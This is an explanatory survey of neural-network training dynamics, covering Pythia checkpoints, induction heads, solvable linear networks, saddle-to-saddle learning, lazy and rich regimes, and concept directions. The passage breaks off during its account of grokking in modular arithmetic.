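# How training shapes what neural networks learn, and how far this lets us predict their behaviour

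## What does it mean to predict a model's behaviour from its training?

Training dynamics are the changes in a neural network's weights, internal activity and outputs during training. The developers of a large language model choose its architecture, its data and the quantity that training should reduce, but the model learns its abilities rather than having them programmed by hand. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the internal mechanisms behind these abilities. Researchers who study training dynamics hope to explain why a network turned out as it did and to predict how the next one will turn out. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal with it.

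### Training in plain steps

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. It computes these probabilities using millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which usually start out random. Trott's *How a model got its weights* gives the example "I like my coffee with cream and", where a good model assigns "sugar" a high probability. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it before seeing it. If the next word is "sugar", a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

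Training averages this loss over a batch of text and computes a gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the average loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Every weight then moves a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Practical training methods rescale the gradient, but the principle is the same. Each update is called a training step, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights after a given step. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023) released a family of models that much of the later research relies on. Each model was trained for 143,000 steps of about two million tokens, or about 300 billion tokens in total.

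Pretraining applies this procedure to a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning continues it on a smaller, chosen set, such as good answers to instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring process rewards some of them, and the updates make rewarded answers more likely. Recent models go through several such stages, so a claim about what training does to a model has to specify the stage. For example, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then training on a further 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then a stage for long documents. The model then goes through fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning.

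A prediction also has to specify whether it concerns the model's representations, capabilities or behaviour. A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which the network encodes an input. A capability is something the model can do under suitable prompting or light further training, and its behaviour is what it does by default. In practice, one of these can change without the others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, describes models whose developers filtered text related to biological hazards out of the pretraining data. Those models never acquired the knowledge, and it is difficult to add through adversarial fine-tuning. Trying to remove such knowledge from a finished model may only suppress the behaviour and leave the capability in place, so a correct prediction of the model's behaviour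 could still be wrong about its capabilities.

The word "emergence" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that an ability appears at some point during one training run, or that it appears in large models but not in small ones. Biderman and colleagues found a case of both in the Pythia models. After 65,000 steps, about 45% of the way through training, accuracy on a task began to correlate with how often the relevant terms occurred in the training data, but only in models with 2.8 billion parameters (weights) or more.

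### Four conditions for testing a prediction

One example is a small model learning to copy repeated text, which must predict the next token in the sequence A B C A B. Barez and colleagues trace how the model's behaviour changes across training checkpoints. Early on, its predictions follow overall token frequencies, and the earlier A B makes no difference. Then, within a narrow window (roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022), components called induction heads form and the model starts to predict C. Suppose a researcher has watched one small model for its first billion tokens, before this change, and wants to make a prediction about copying.

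The easiest prediction is about a later point in the same training run, because the current weights, the data and their order are already fixed. But the model's copying score has been flat so far, and extrapolating from it would lead a researcher to predict that the model will never learn to copy. To predict that it will, the researcher needs either an internal quantity that is already changing or knowledge from other runs.

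The next case is a new seed, which means the same configuration trained with different random initial weights and a different order of data. How well a researcher can predict the result depends on what is being predicted. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The models generally began to give better than random answers at around step 1,000, close to the token count at which induction heads form, so a forecast of timing would probably have done well. A forecast of individual answers would not have done well, because agreement between seeds on multiple-choice questions settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and stayed there to the end of training. Two of the fifty runs, both at the largest size, had sudden spikes in the loss and finished as outliers.

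Under the third condition the model is larger. Copying again looks like a favourable case for prediction, since van der Wal and colleagues cite work by Tigges and colleagues in which induction heads and several other circuits appeared in Pythia models between 2 and 10 billion tokens into training, regardless of model size. Other abilities are harder to predict from small models. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) discusses a chess task in which only large models could find a checkmate in one move, while the ability to offer legal moves had been improving steadily. Legal moves would therefore have given someone studying small models a hint that checkmates did not, though it is easy to pick out the right hint afterwards.

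The last kind of change is to the data or the objective. Barez and colleagues report experiments by Chan and colleagues in which small networks trained on artificial sequences learned to use examples in the prompt only if the data were bursty, with the same items recurring close together, and had a long tail of rare classes. With uniform data, the networks stored the associations in their weights instead. A forecast based only on the amount of training ("copying appears after about 2.5 billion tokens") doesn't account for such a change, but one based on a mechanism ("copying appears when the data contain enough repetition to reward it") might still hold. A new objective could have a subtler effect. For example, a reward that penalised repetition might stop the model from copying without removing its ability to copy.

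The order of the four is rough, since a thousandfold increase in size may well take a forecaster further from known cases than a small change in the data mixture. In all four, a forecast counts only if the forecaster fixed it before seeing the result. Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all the evidence for internal early-warning signs fails this requirement, because researchers study the finished mechanism, construct a measure of it, and then apply that measure to checkpoints saved earlier in training. Saved checkpoints can still provide a valid test if the researcher settles the measure and its threshold on one seed and then applies both, unchanged, to another.

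### The case for studying training, and four objections

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) make the fullest recent argument for this research in *Position*. They use "fix it in post", a phrase from film production, to describe the habit of training a model first and patching its faults later. For example, when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", the company silently added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which changed the pictures but not the model. Safety fine-tuning can be just as shallow. It may fail when a user puts a question in the past tense or in a language with little training data, or after further fine-tuning on harmless text. They want researchers to ask why such faults develop. The example they hope to follow is the scaling law, a formula that forecasts a model's final loss from its size and computing budget,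 and they would like similar forecasts for capabilities, biases and safety.

They measure progress by a ladder with three rungs, each of which is supposed to require the ones below it. Prediction means forecasting a property of the model from its training setup before the run ends, and ideally before it begins. Intervention means noticing during the run that it is heading toward an undesirable result and redirecting it. Design means choosing the desired properties first and then constructing a training procedure that reliably produces them. They acknowledge that none of the three amounts to an explanation, since one can predict by fitting a curve to past runs and can find a recipe by searching through enough configurations.

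People can also change a model's behaviour by intervening in its training without first forecasting the size of the effect. For the Pythia paper, Biderman and colleagues retrained the last 7% and the last 21% of a run with most pronouns changed to feminine forms, and measured bias fell on the benchmark they had targeted. Choosing training that will produce a specified behaviour is still out of reach, even for some modest goals. For example, a developer might want an image model to depict women in each profession at the rate found in US labour statistics. Biderman and colleagues report that no known method achieves this, including matching the training data to that rate.

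The 2026 paper's best example of prediction concerns memorisation. The Pythia team guessed beforehand that models would be more likely to memorise text seen late in training. Their own experiment found no effect of position, but later studies with better methods did. The 2026 paper counts this as science working properly, which seems fair, but for a while the published result wrongly contradicted a correct prediction because the method used to test it was too crude.

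Biderman and colleagues list four opposing views. One is that there is no need to wait for theory, because large experiments, benchmarks and patches keep producing better systems. They accept that engineering has succeeded but reply that its success is local, because engineers cannot foresee failures and what works at one scale gives limited guidance at the next. They do not try to count how often the lack of theory causes problems.

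Others hold that networks are too complex, or their training too random, for any theory to work. The objection about randomness has a strong reply, since thermodynamics and genetics both use statistics to describe random processes successfully. The reply to the objection about complexity is weaker, because although scaling laws show that an average over very many predictions behaves regularly, a single ability may not.

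A newer proposal is to automate the research by letting AI systems form hypotheses and run experiments, whether or not people can follow the reasoning. The paper argues that this would speed up the production of models whose failures nobody understands. This is a good objection to opaque optimisation, but it does not rule out an automated process that states its forecasts in advance and has them scored like anyone else's. The paper does not consider this possibility.

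Some people who work on AI safety say that harms are happening now and that post-training fixes are what is available. Biderman and colleagues agree that such fixes are often necessary and offer their programme as a supplement. But they also blame recurring failures, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), directly on the attitude that problems can be fixed after training. The closest to a direct test of this claim is the set of models with filtered pretraining data, and those cover only one kind of knowledge.

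### How researchers test a link between training and behaviour

All of this depends on saved checkpoints that outsiders can examine. The Pythia suite has eight model sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained once on the full data and once on a version without near-duplicates. Models trained on the same version saw the same text in the same order. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one at the start, ten at doubling intervals up to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps after that. *LLM360* (2023) aimed to bring the same openness to more modern training, and its successor *LLM360 K2* (2025) provides 140 checkpoints of a 65-billion-parameter model. The newest releases also cover later stages of training. Ettinger and colleagues published checkpoints and data for every stage of Olmo 3, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces checkpoints from each major stage through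 to reinforcement learning.

Researchers can check whether a finding holds across several suites. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) does this with Pythia, two generations of OLMo, and LLM360 models trained on code-heavy and on ordinary text. It sampled about twenty checkpoints per model, over up to the first trillion tokens. Checkpoints that far apart are suitable for studying slow changes but could miss the point when copying appears. Even Pythia's regular schedule has only one checkpoint, at step 2,000, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Repeated training runs with different random seeds are even scarcer than checkpoints. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because they lacked computing power, and the ten-seed set of 7-billion-parameter models that they mention was not public.

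Researchers train probes to see what a network encodes at a given checkpoint. A probe is a small classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input and tries to recover some property, such as a word's part of speech. If a probe is trained only to predict the correct labels, with no penalty for complexity, it can learn to map even random activity to them. Van der Wal and colleagues therefore penalised complicated probes and used the untrained network at step 0 as a baseline. Even then, a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it.

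A match between two curves across checkpoints, one for an internal structure and one for a behaviour, is weak evidence that the structure causes the behaviour, because almost everything changes as training proceeds. At around step 1,000 in the Pythia models, induction heads start to form, benchmark answers stop being random, and the models have just acquired gender agreement along with an abrupt preference for male words. Trott found that they begin to separate the senses of ambiguous words at about the same step. Any of these changes would correlate with any other, and with the step count itself. Comparing runs with different random seeds is a useful check. Chen and colleagues saw attention to grammatical structure rise shortly before grammatical ability in each run of BERT, a model that learns by filling in masked words, but the two measures showed no correlation across seeds.

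Ablation tests the link directly by disabling a component and measuring how much performance drops. Trott and a co-author looked for attention heads (the components that move information between positions in the text) that linked an ambiguous word to its clue, such as "lamb" to "marinated", and did so more strongly as the model got better at telling meanings apart. They then disabled those heads at every checkpoint. This reduced performance more than disabling random heads did, but it had no effect early in training, before the ability existed. In larger models performance dropped only slightly because other heads did similar work, so a small effect there does not rule out a component's involvement.

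Activation patching is more specific. The researcher runs the model on A B C A B and on A B D A B, copies one component's activity from the first run into the second, and checks whether the prediction moves from D towards C. If it does, that component carries information that helps determine the prediction.

Both methods work on a network whose weights are already fixed. Chen and colleagues point out that a component may appear essential only because it has become entangled with others, and that its necessity in the finished network does not show whether it was necessary during learning. Testing that requires changing when the mechanism forms and checking whether the behaviour then appears earlier or later too. Olsson and colleagues did this for copying by altering the architecture so that the induction mechanism could form more easily. According to Barez and colleagues, the jump in the ability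 to learn from the prompt then came earlier in deeper models, and it appeared in one-layer models that otherwise never show it.

Chen and colleagues did something similar for grammar by adding a term to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention between grammatically linked words

A positive λ discourages such attention and a negative one encourages it. Models discouraged from it throughout training never developed complex grammatical ability. That result alone is ambiguous, because the finished models also lacked the attention pattern when tested, and an ordinary ablation might have done the same harm. The runs in which the penalty stopped partway are more informative. Models trained without the penalty after the first 3,000 steps recovered and for a time outperformed normal ones. Models whose penalty was removed after about step 6,000, when a competing strategy had begun to develop,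 did worse, and the attention pattern stayed suppressed long after the penalty ended.

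## Why do networks learn some things before others?

Chen and colleagues could suppress a model's grammatical ability by penalising an attention pattern, but they could not calculate beforehand when that pattern would form in an ordinary training run. Researchers can do that kind of calculation for a few very simple networks. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the best-known case in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. Their formula uses the training data, the learning rate and the size of the initial weights to predict the order in which the network will learn the patterns in the data and roughly how long each will take.

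### A network simple enough to solve

The network consists of two layers of weights. It turns an input x into an output y = W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights (matrices). The second layer changes how the network learns, but it doesn't let the network compute anything a single layer couldn't, since the product of two matrices is another matrix.

Suppose the inputs identify living things (canary, salmon, oak, rose) and the outputs are their properties (moves, has wings, has roots). The input-output correlation matrix, C, records how strongly each input is associated with each property in the training data. Singular value decomposition splits C into separate patterns. Each pattern links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs and has a strength, s. In this example, the strongest pattern would probably separate animals from plants, and a weaker one would separate birds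 from fish.

Saxe and colleagues assume that the input features are uncorrelated and equally variable, which practitioners can arrange by "whitening" the data. If the learning rate is small, gradient descent on the squared error then follows two equations:

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁)

τ dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

Time t counts passes through the training data, τ is one divided by the learning rate, and C − W₂W₁ is whatever the network has still to learn. In general the patterns interfere with one another, because they share the hidden layer between W₁ and W₂. To prevent this, Saxe and colleagues choose initial weights that give each pattern its own direction in the hidden layer, at right angles to all the others. Let a be the strength of the connection from a pattern's inputs to the hidden layer, and b the strength of the connection from there to its outputs. The equations for that pattern no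 longer involve any other:

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

Under these equations a² − b² never changes, so if a and b start equal they stay equal. What matters for the output is their product, u = ab, which is the amount of the pattern that the network has learned so far. By the product rule, u changes at the rate (a² + b²)(s − ab)/τ, and with a = b this becomes

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow while u is small, fastest when u is half of s, and slow again near the end. The slow start comes from having two layers. The gradient for a is proportional to b and the gradient for b is proportional to a, so both change slowly while both are tiny. With whitened inputs, the network learns some patterns before others only because it has a second layer. A single layer of weights would follow τ du/dt = s − u instead, so it would start at full speed and reach the halfway point of every pattern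 at the same time, 0.69τ, regardless of the pattern's strength.

Solving the equation gives the time at which the network has learned half of a pattern, starting from u₀:

t = (τ/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀)

With u₀ = 0.001, this is about 1.04τ for a pattern of strength 4 and 3.45τ for a pattern of strength 1. The table shows both patterns over one run. The error is the sum of (4 − u)² for the strong pattern and (1 − u)² for the weak one.

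| Time | Strong pattern learned | Weak pattern learned | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.1% | 17.0 |
| 0.5τ | 1.3% | 0.3% | 16.6 |
| 1τ | 43% | 0.7% | 6.2 |
| 1.5τ | 98% | 2% | 0.97 |
| 2τ | over 99.9% | 5% | 0.90 |
| 3.5τ | over 99.9% | 52% | 0.23 |
| 5τ | over 99.9% | 96% | 0.002 |

The error stays almost flat, drops suddenly, flattens out again just below 1, and then drops a second time, even though nothing sudden happens in the equation. During the first 0.5τ, the error falls by less than 3%, while u for the strong pattern grows more than fiftyfold, from 0.001 to about 0.054. A researcher could predict the drop by extrapolating u, but would get no warning from the error alone. In this network, u is a progress measure, and there is a proof that it works.

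The initial weights affect the timing far more than the order. If u₀ is a thousand times smaller, the halfway times become 1.90τ and 6.91τ. Both plateaus get longer, but the network still learns the strong pattern first. A new seed that changes u₀ slightly would shift the times slightly, but would probably not reverse the order unless two patterns were almost equally strong.

### Where the solution applies

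Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with simulations in which the weights started small but random, so the patterns did interfere. The data were 32 items with 1,000 properties each, generated from a branching tree so closely related items shared more properties. The formula fitted the learning curves reasonably well. It also fitted a network with a tanh nonlinearity (a function that flattens out for large inputs), although they warn that this probably depends on the task. Tanh is nearly a straight line around zero, so a network with small weights starts out almost linear, but they don't expect the formula to stay accurate once the weights have grown.

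The networks learned broad distinctions before fine ones, much as infants do when they learn categories. According to a review, *Neural networks* (2023), a 2019 follow-up by Saxe and others found that linear networks reproduce several more features of how concepts develop, including which members of a category seem typical. These are qualitative matches to facts that psychologists already knew, so they are weaker evidence than the simulated learning curves.

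The theory also covers deeper networks. With D layers of weights, the equation becomes

τ du/dt = D u^(2 − 2/D) (s − u)

For large D, growth near zero is even slower relative to later growth, which makes the plateau flatter and the drop steeper. Saxe and colleagues predicted that the best learning rate would shrink in proportion to 1/depth and that, with this rate, learning time would level off as networks got deeper. They found both effects when they trained linear networks of 3 to 100 layers on images of handwritten digits, starting from the specially aligned weights. When the networks started from ordinary random weights, scaled in the usual way, learning time kept growing with depth. The alignment assumption therefore causes little error for shallow networks but a lot for very deep ones.

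The solution also predicts what the network will have learned by the end of training. If the hidden layer has only ten units, the network will learn the ten strongest patterns and never learn the rest.

### From one saddle to the next

The flat stretches in the table occur when training passes near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the error falls in some directions and rises in others. One saddle is at a = b = 0, where the error falls if a and b grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. Gradients near a saddle are very small, so progress is slow until some small component of the weights has grown enough to move the network away. The plateau at an error of about 1 occurs near another saddle, where the network has learned the strong pattern and hardly begun on the weak one.

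Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extend this picture to networks with nonlinearities, convolutions (small filters that slide across an image) or attention. They describe each layer as a set of interchangeable units, which may be neurons, filters or attention heads. If a network with one unit is trained until it can improve no further, a network with a hundred units can reproduce that solution exactly, for example by setting the other 99 to zero in an architecture where a zeroed unit has no effect. They prove that the reproduced solution is also a point of zero gradient. Under mild conditions it is a saddle, because the extra units make it possible to reduce the loss further.

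They also prove that a large network can keep behaving like a small one as long as its weights maintain a certain structure. For instance, two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. In the simplest case, after training leaves the saddle of a one-unit network, the large network acts as if it had two units until it reaches the saddle of a two-unit network, and so on. Each stage is more complex than the last in that it needs more units. In a linear network, this means learning more patterns. In a network of ReLUs (units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged), it means learning a function with more kinks.

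Zhang and colleagues find two reasons why units join in one or a few at a time, depending on the architecture. In linear networks, the cause is the data, as in Saxe's solution. All the units grow together along the strongest remaining pattern. In a simplified form of attention, the cause is the initial weights. Their growth resembles the equation dv/dt = v², so larger weights grow disproportionately fast. If two heads start with weights of 0.010 and 0.005, the second is still at about 0.0099 when the first reaches 1, so a twofold difference has become a hundredfold one. The first head therefore learns something useful before the second has grown much.

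This distinction leads to different predictions for the two architectures, which Zhang and colleagues checked in simulations with three patterns in the data:

- Making the patterns more equal in strength should shorten the plateaus in both. When the strengths were exactly equal, the linear network kept only its initial plateau, while the attention network still had several.
- Adding units should make little difference to a linear network. It should shorten the plateaus in attention, because with more random starting values the largest ones lie closer together. Both predictions held.
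- Larger random initial weights should shorten the plateaus, because training then passes further from the saddles. This held too, and at intermediate sizes the networks still learned in roughly the same order, without clear steps.

They also found that the first plateau disappears if the initial weights are large but already have the structure of a smaller network. The loss then falls immediately, and the plateaus come later. They believe nobody had observed this before, which makes it a better test of the theory than the plateaus that were already known.

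The forecasts are for small networks trained on artificial data, and the analysis of the dynamics covers only two-layer networks and relies partly on heuristic arguments. Deep networks in the simulations also often moved from saddle to saddle, but there is no general theory of which layer takes on new units at each stage. Some architectures are exceptions. A tanh network with small initial weights begins by learning one strong pattern, as a linear network does. But nothing then keeps it close to the solution of a one-unit network, so it probably doesn't go through the same stages in general. A plateau in another network may therefore have a different cause.

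A forecast should carry over well to a new seed if the data determine the pace of learning. But if the initial weights determine it, the lengths of the plateaus may vary even on the same data, because the seed determines which head develops first and how far ahead it gets.

### Lazy and rich learning

If the initial weights are large enough, the stages disappear and training may enter a regime called lazy learning, in which a network can fit its data while its internal features hardly change. In rich learning, the features change substantially. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an experiment by Chizat and colleagues that switches between the two by changing only a multiplier on the network's output.

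The multiplier works by changing how far the weights have to move. Take a network with one weight in each layer and output m × a × b, where m is the multiplier and a and b both start at 1. Training has to raise the output by 1. If m is 30, a and b each need to grow by less than 2%, so the error is gone before the weights have changed noticeably. If m is 0.1, the product ab has to go from 1 to 11, so each weight must more than triple.

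The experiment trained a network of 200 ReLU neurons with two-dimensional inputs to imitate a "teacher" network of three neurons. With a multiplier of 0.1, the neurons' weights grew and gathered around the directions the teacher used. With a multiplier of 30, the weights stayed almost where they had started, although the loss still fell.

Lazy learning is much easier to predict. When the weights barely move, a straight-line approximation around their starting values describes the network well:

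f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ stands for all the weights and θ₀ for their initial values. The approximation may depend on x in a complicated way, but it is linear in the weights, so training reduces to a form of linear regression. The gradients at θ₀ define a measure of similarity between inputs, called the neural tangent kernel. Theorists can use this kernel and the structure of the data to calculate quite accurately how well such a network will do on new examples.

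That accuracy applies to networks that lack much of what makes deep learning useful. Simon and colleagues point out that the approximation often overestimates how much data a real network needs, because real networks learn features suited to the task. Whether a wide network's learning is lazy or rich also depends on how its output is scaled. As the network gets wider, dividing the output by the square root of the width leads towards lazy learning, while dividing by the width keeps learning rich. Anyone forecasting that a larger model will behave like a smaller one therefore needs to specify how the developers scaled the output and the initial weights.

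The shape of the loss curve is also not a reliable guide to whether learning is lazy or rich. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear network whose loss fell in a smooth exponential, which researchers often associate with lazy learning, but it learned the same kind of compact solution as a rich network. It had started with large weights in which the necessary number of units was already active.

### How concept directions form

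Many methods for reading or steering a model assume that a concept corresponds to a single direction in its internal activity. If so, the step from "man" to "woman" should point the same way as the step from "king" to "queen". *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) works out how this alignment changes during training in another solvable network.

Their data contain red and blue squares and circles. They take the network's average activity for red squares minus that for red circles, do the same for blue, and use the cosine of the angle between the two differences as a score. A score of 1 means that shape has the same direction in both colours. An interaction pattern, which groups red squares with blue circles and blue squares with red circles, lowers the score. The score is (1 − r)/(1 + r), where r is the strength of the interaction pattern divided by the strength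 of the shape pattern.

The inputs and the training targets each have their own r. Yang and colleagues prove that, at the end of training, r in the network's hidden layer is the square root of the product of the two. For example, if r is 0.4 in the inputs (a score of 0.43) and 0.1 in the targets (a score of 0.82), the final r is 0.2 and the score is 0.67. If either the inputs or the targets have no interaction, alignment becomes perfect, as earlier theories had concluded for ordinary classification tasks.

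If the two values of r multiply to less than 1, the network learns the shape pattern faster than the interaction. An alignment score that starts below this final value therefore rises above it, then falls back as the interaction catches up. The smaller the initial weights, the closer the peak comes to 1 and the longer the score stays there, with no upper limit on the delay. This makes it hard to forecast the end of the run from a later checkpoint, since a concept could look perfectly linear throughout the observed period and its score could still fall afterwards. With large initial weights, in the lazy regime, the score doesn't overshoot.

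Extra layers raise the final score if the targets are better aligned than the inputs. In the same example, using eight hidden layers instead of one would raise it from 0.67 to about 0.79. Exact solutions for these effects require strong assumptions, including a symmetrical arrangement of the data and an output layer that adjusts instantly to the rest of the network. To test the theory without these assumptions, Yang and colleagues trained small image networks on pictures of coloured shapes, with 20 seeds for each setting. As the theory predicts, the highest score during training fell as the initial weights got larger, and the final score rose with depth and from layer to layer. The results matched the theory in the direction of the effects, but not in their exact size.

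With ReLU units, the inputs matter more and the targets less, so even perfect targets no longer guarantee a perfect score. Yang and colleagues also proved that, in very wide two-layer networks, alignment after a ReLU or erf (another common nonlinearity) is never stronger than before it. This suggested removing the nonlinearity from one block of a large finished model to see whether the concepts line up better. In Google's language model Gemma 4, alignment improved for all 18 translation concepts they tested, such as English to Spanish. Probes generalised at least as well as before for 17 of the 18, with an average gain in accuracy of about one percentage point. The theorem has held up well outside the networks for which they proved it, but this experiment compares two versions of a finished model, so it doesn't test their predictions about how alignment changes during training.

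### What counts as simple?

Networks often learn simple things first, but "simple" can mean several things. This section has already covered some of them, such as a strong pattern in the data or a function that needs few units, and two other definitions are common. Rahaman and colleagues (2019) found that networks tend to learn low-frequency functions first, meaning functions whose output changes gradually as the input changes. Refinetti and colleagues (2023) looked at the statistics of the data. As Biderman and colleagues summarise their result, a network first uses differences between class averages, then how pairs of features vary together, and only later statistics that involve three or more features.

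Belrose and colleagues (2024) found the same progression with real data. They tested networks on artificial examples that shared only the simpler statistics of the real ones. The loss on these examples fell at first, then rose as the networks came to rely on information that the examples lacked. The predictions of language models similarly match the frequencies of single words first, then of pairs, then of longer sequences.

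Forecasts based on low frequency and on low-order statistics can differ for the same task, because frequency describes a function and the statistics describe a set of data. Suppose the inputs are points on a line, with points near zero in one class and points further out, on both sides, in the other. The rule is gradual and has a low frequency. Yet both classes have an average of zero, so a network that relied on averages alone could not tell them apart. Moving the points along the line would change the averages without changing the frequency of the rule.

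Biderman and colleagues suggest a possible way to unite them. Networks may just favour patterns that occur disproportionately often, and natural data are rich in gradual changes and low-order statistics. Saxe's solution fits this idea, because the order of learning in it depends only on the strength of each pattern. If the suggestion is right, training on a dataset where complicated patterns are more common than simple ones should reverse the usual order.

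It's currently easier to recognise simplicity after training than to predict it. Biderman and colleagues give the example of OpenFold, a network that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Early checkpoints produced something close to the best possible flattened versions of the final structures, as if the network had learned one spatial dimension after another. This looks very much like a simplicity bias, but they say it's unclear which of the theories it supports, or whether any could have predicted it.

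### Is a general theory emerging?

Simon and colleagues believe results like these are the beginnings of a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. It would start from the equations of training and predict averages and other large-scale quantities, much as physics predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule. They point to five lines of evidence.

Five lines of research address how training shapes what neural networks learn. The first studies networks simple enough to solve mathematically, and the second studies the simplifications that appear when width or depth becomes infinite. The third looks for empirical laws, such as scaling laws. Another such law is that, in full-batch training with learning rate η, the sharpest curvature of the loss surface tends to rise to about 2/η and stay there. The fourth has improved our understanding of training settings such as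 the learning rate. The fifth has found that networks with different architectures or data often develop similar representations, though how similar they look depends on the method of comparison.

The evidence that theory can forecast training results is uneven. Work on training settings has had the clearest success across model sizes. If developers scale the weights and learning rates correctly, they can tune the learning rate on a narrow model and use it on a much wider one. Scaling laws are also very useful, but they are power laws whose exponents researchers have to measure, because nobody can yet calculate them in advance across realistic settings.

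Some critics object that decades of effort have produced no theory. Simon and colleagues reply that large, successful networks are recent, that experiments on them are cheap and precise, and that other sciences also took decades. Critics also complain that solvable models are far too primitive to explain large language models. Simon and colleagues answer that partial theories already help with tasks such as scaling the learning rate. This shows that a partial theory can be useful, but it gives little reason to expect that such theories will eventually add up to an explanation of a language model. Simon and colleagues agree with critics who say a theory of data is needed, and want one as part of the same project.

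Others argue that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think it more likely that human experts will remain involved, and add that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can follow. Their prediction about experts is a guess, but overseers would need such a theory even if the guess were wrong.

The solvable models leave out a great deal. Deep linear networks have realistic training dynamics but can only learn linear functions of their inputs. Lazy networks can learn complicated functions but not new features. Some newer models can do both, but each relies on special assumptions about the data, and no common framework connects them. Researchers also lack a good mathematical description of natural data and a settled explanation of why Adam, a training method that adapts the step size for each weight, works better on language models than plain gradient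 descent.

Another objection is that equations for weights are too fine-grained to capture a model's high-level behaviour, which is what matters. Simon and colleagues largely accept this. They compare their theory to physics, the study of circuits to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities and goals to psychology, and they expect to need all three. In Saxe's network, a researcher can see that the strongest pattern separates animals from plants. In a language model, a researcher would first have to find out which patterns in the text correspond to a behaviour before using a theory of learning order to predict when that behaviour would appear.

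## Why does generalisation sometimes arrive long after memorisation?

In Saxe's linear networks, the plateaus are in the training error. Other networks get all their training examples right early, keep failing on new ones for a very long time, and then learn to get those right too. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported this delay and gave it its name.

### The first report

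Their networks had to fill in the blanks in tables of simple operations, such as division modulo 97. Modular arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock, so modulo 97 the sum 96 + 2 is 1. Each number was a separate token, and nothing in the input showed that 5 comes between 4 and 6. The researchers trained the networks on a random selection of the equations and tested them on the rest.

In the best-known run, a small transformer trained on half of the division table got nearly all the training equations right in under 1,000 steps. On the held-out equations, it did hardly better than chance until about step 100,000, and it needed almost a million steps to get nearly all of them right. Its held-out loss rose between roughly step 100 and step 100,000. A developer who followed the common practice of stopping when held-out loss rises would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

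The delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. In one experiment, networks learned to fill in a table showing how permutations of five objects combine. When the training set contained about 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points would make that time five to eight times as long. With much more data, training and held-out accuracy rose more or less together.

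Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the data needed to generalise compared with most other changes tested. Grokking didn't require it: the million-step run, meant to show how late generalisation can begin, used no weight decay. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, generalisation didn't begin within the allotted steps, even when the network was trained on 95% of the table.

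### How a network adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a one-layer transformer does once it has grokked addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, with weight decay. The finished network adds by rotating around a circle:

1. The embedding (the first table of weights) turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is called the frequency.
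2. The middle layers multiply these values to add the two angles: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output weights give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is 1 if c is correct and lower otherwise.
4. The network adds up the scores from several frequencies.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, which is 2. At frequency 1, each unit is a turn of about 51.4°. The number 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and 4 has cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The identities give −0.22 and 0.97 for the sum, the same point on the circle as the number 2. The scores are:

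| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

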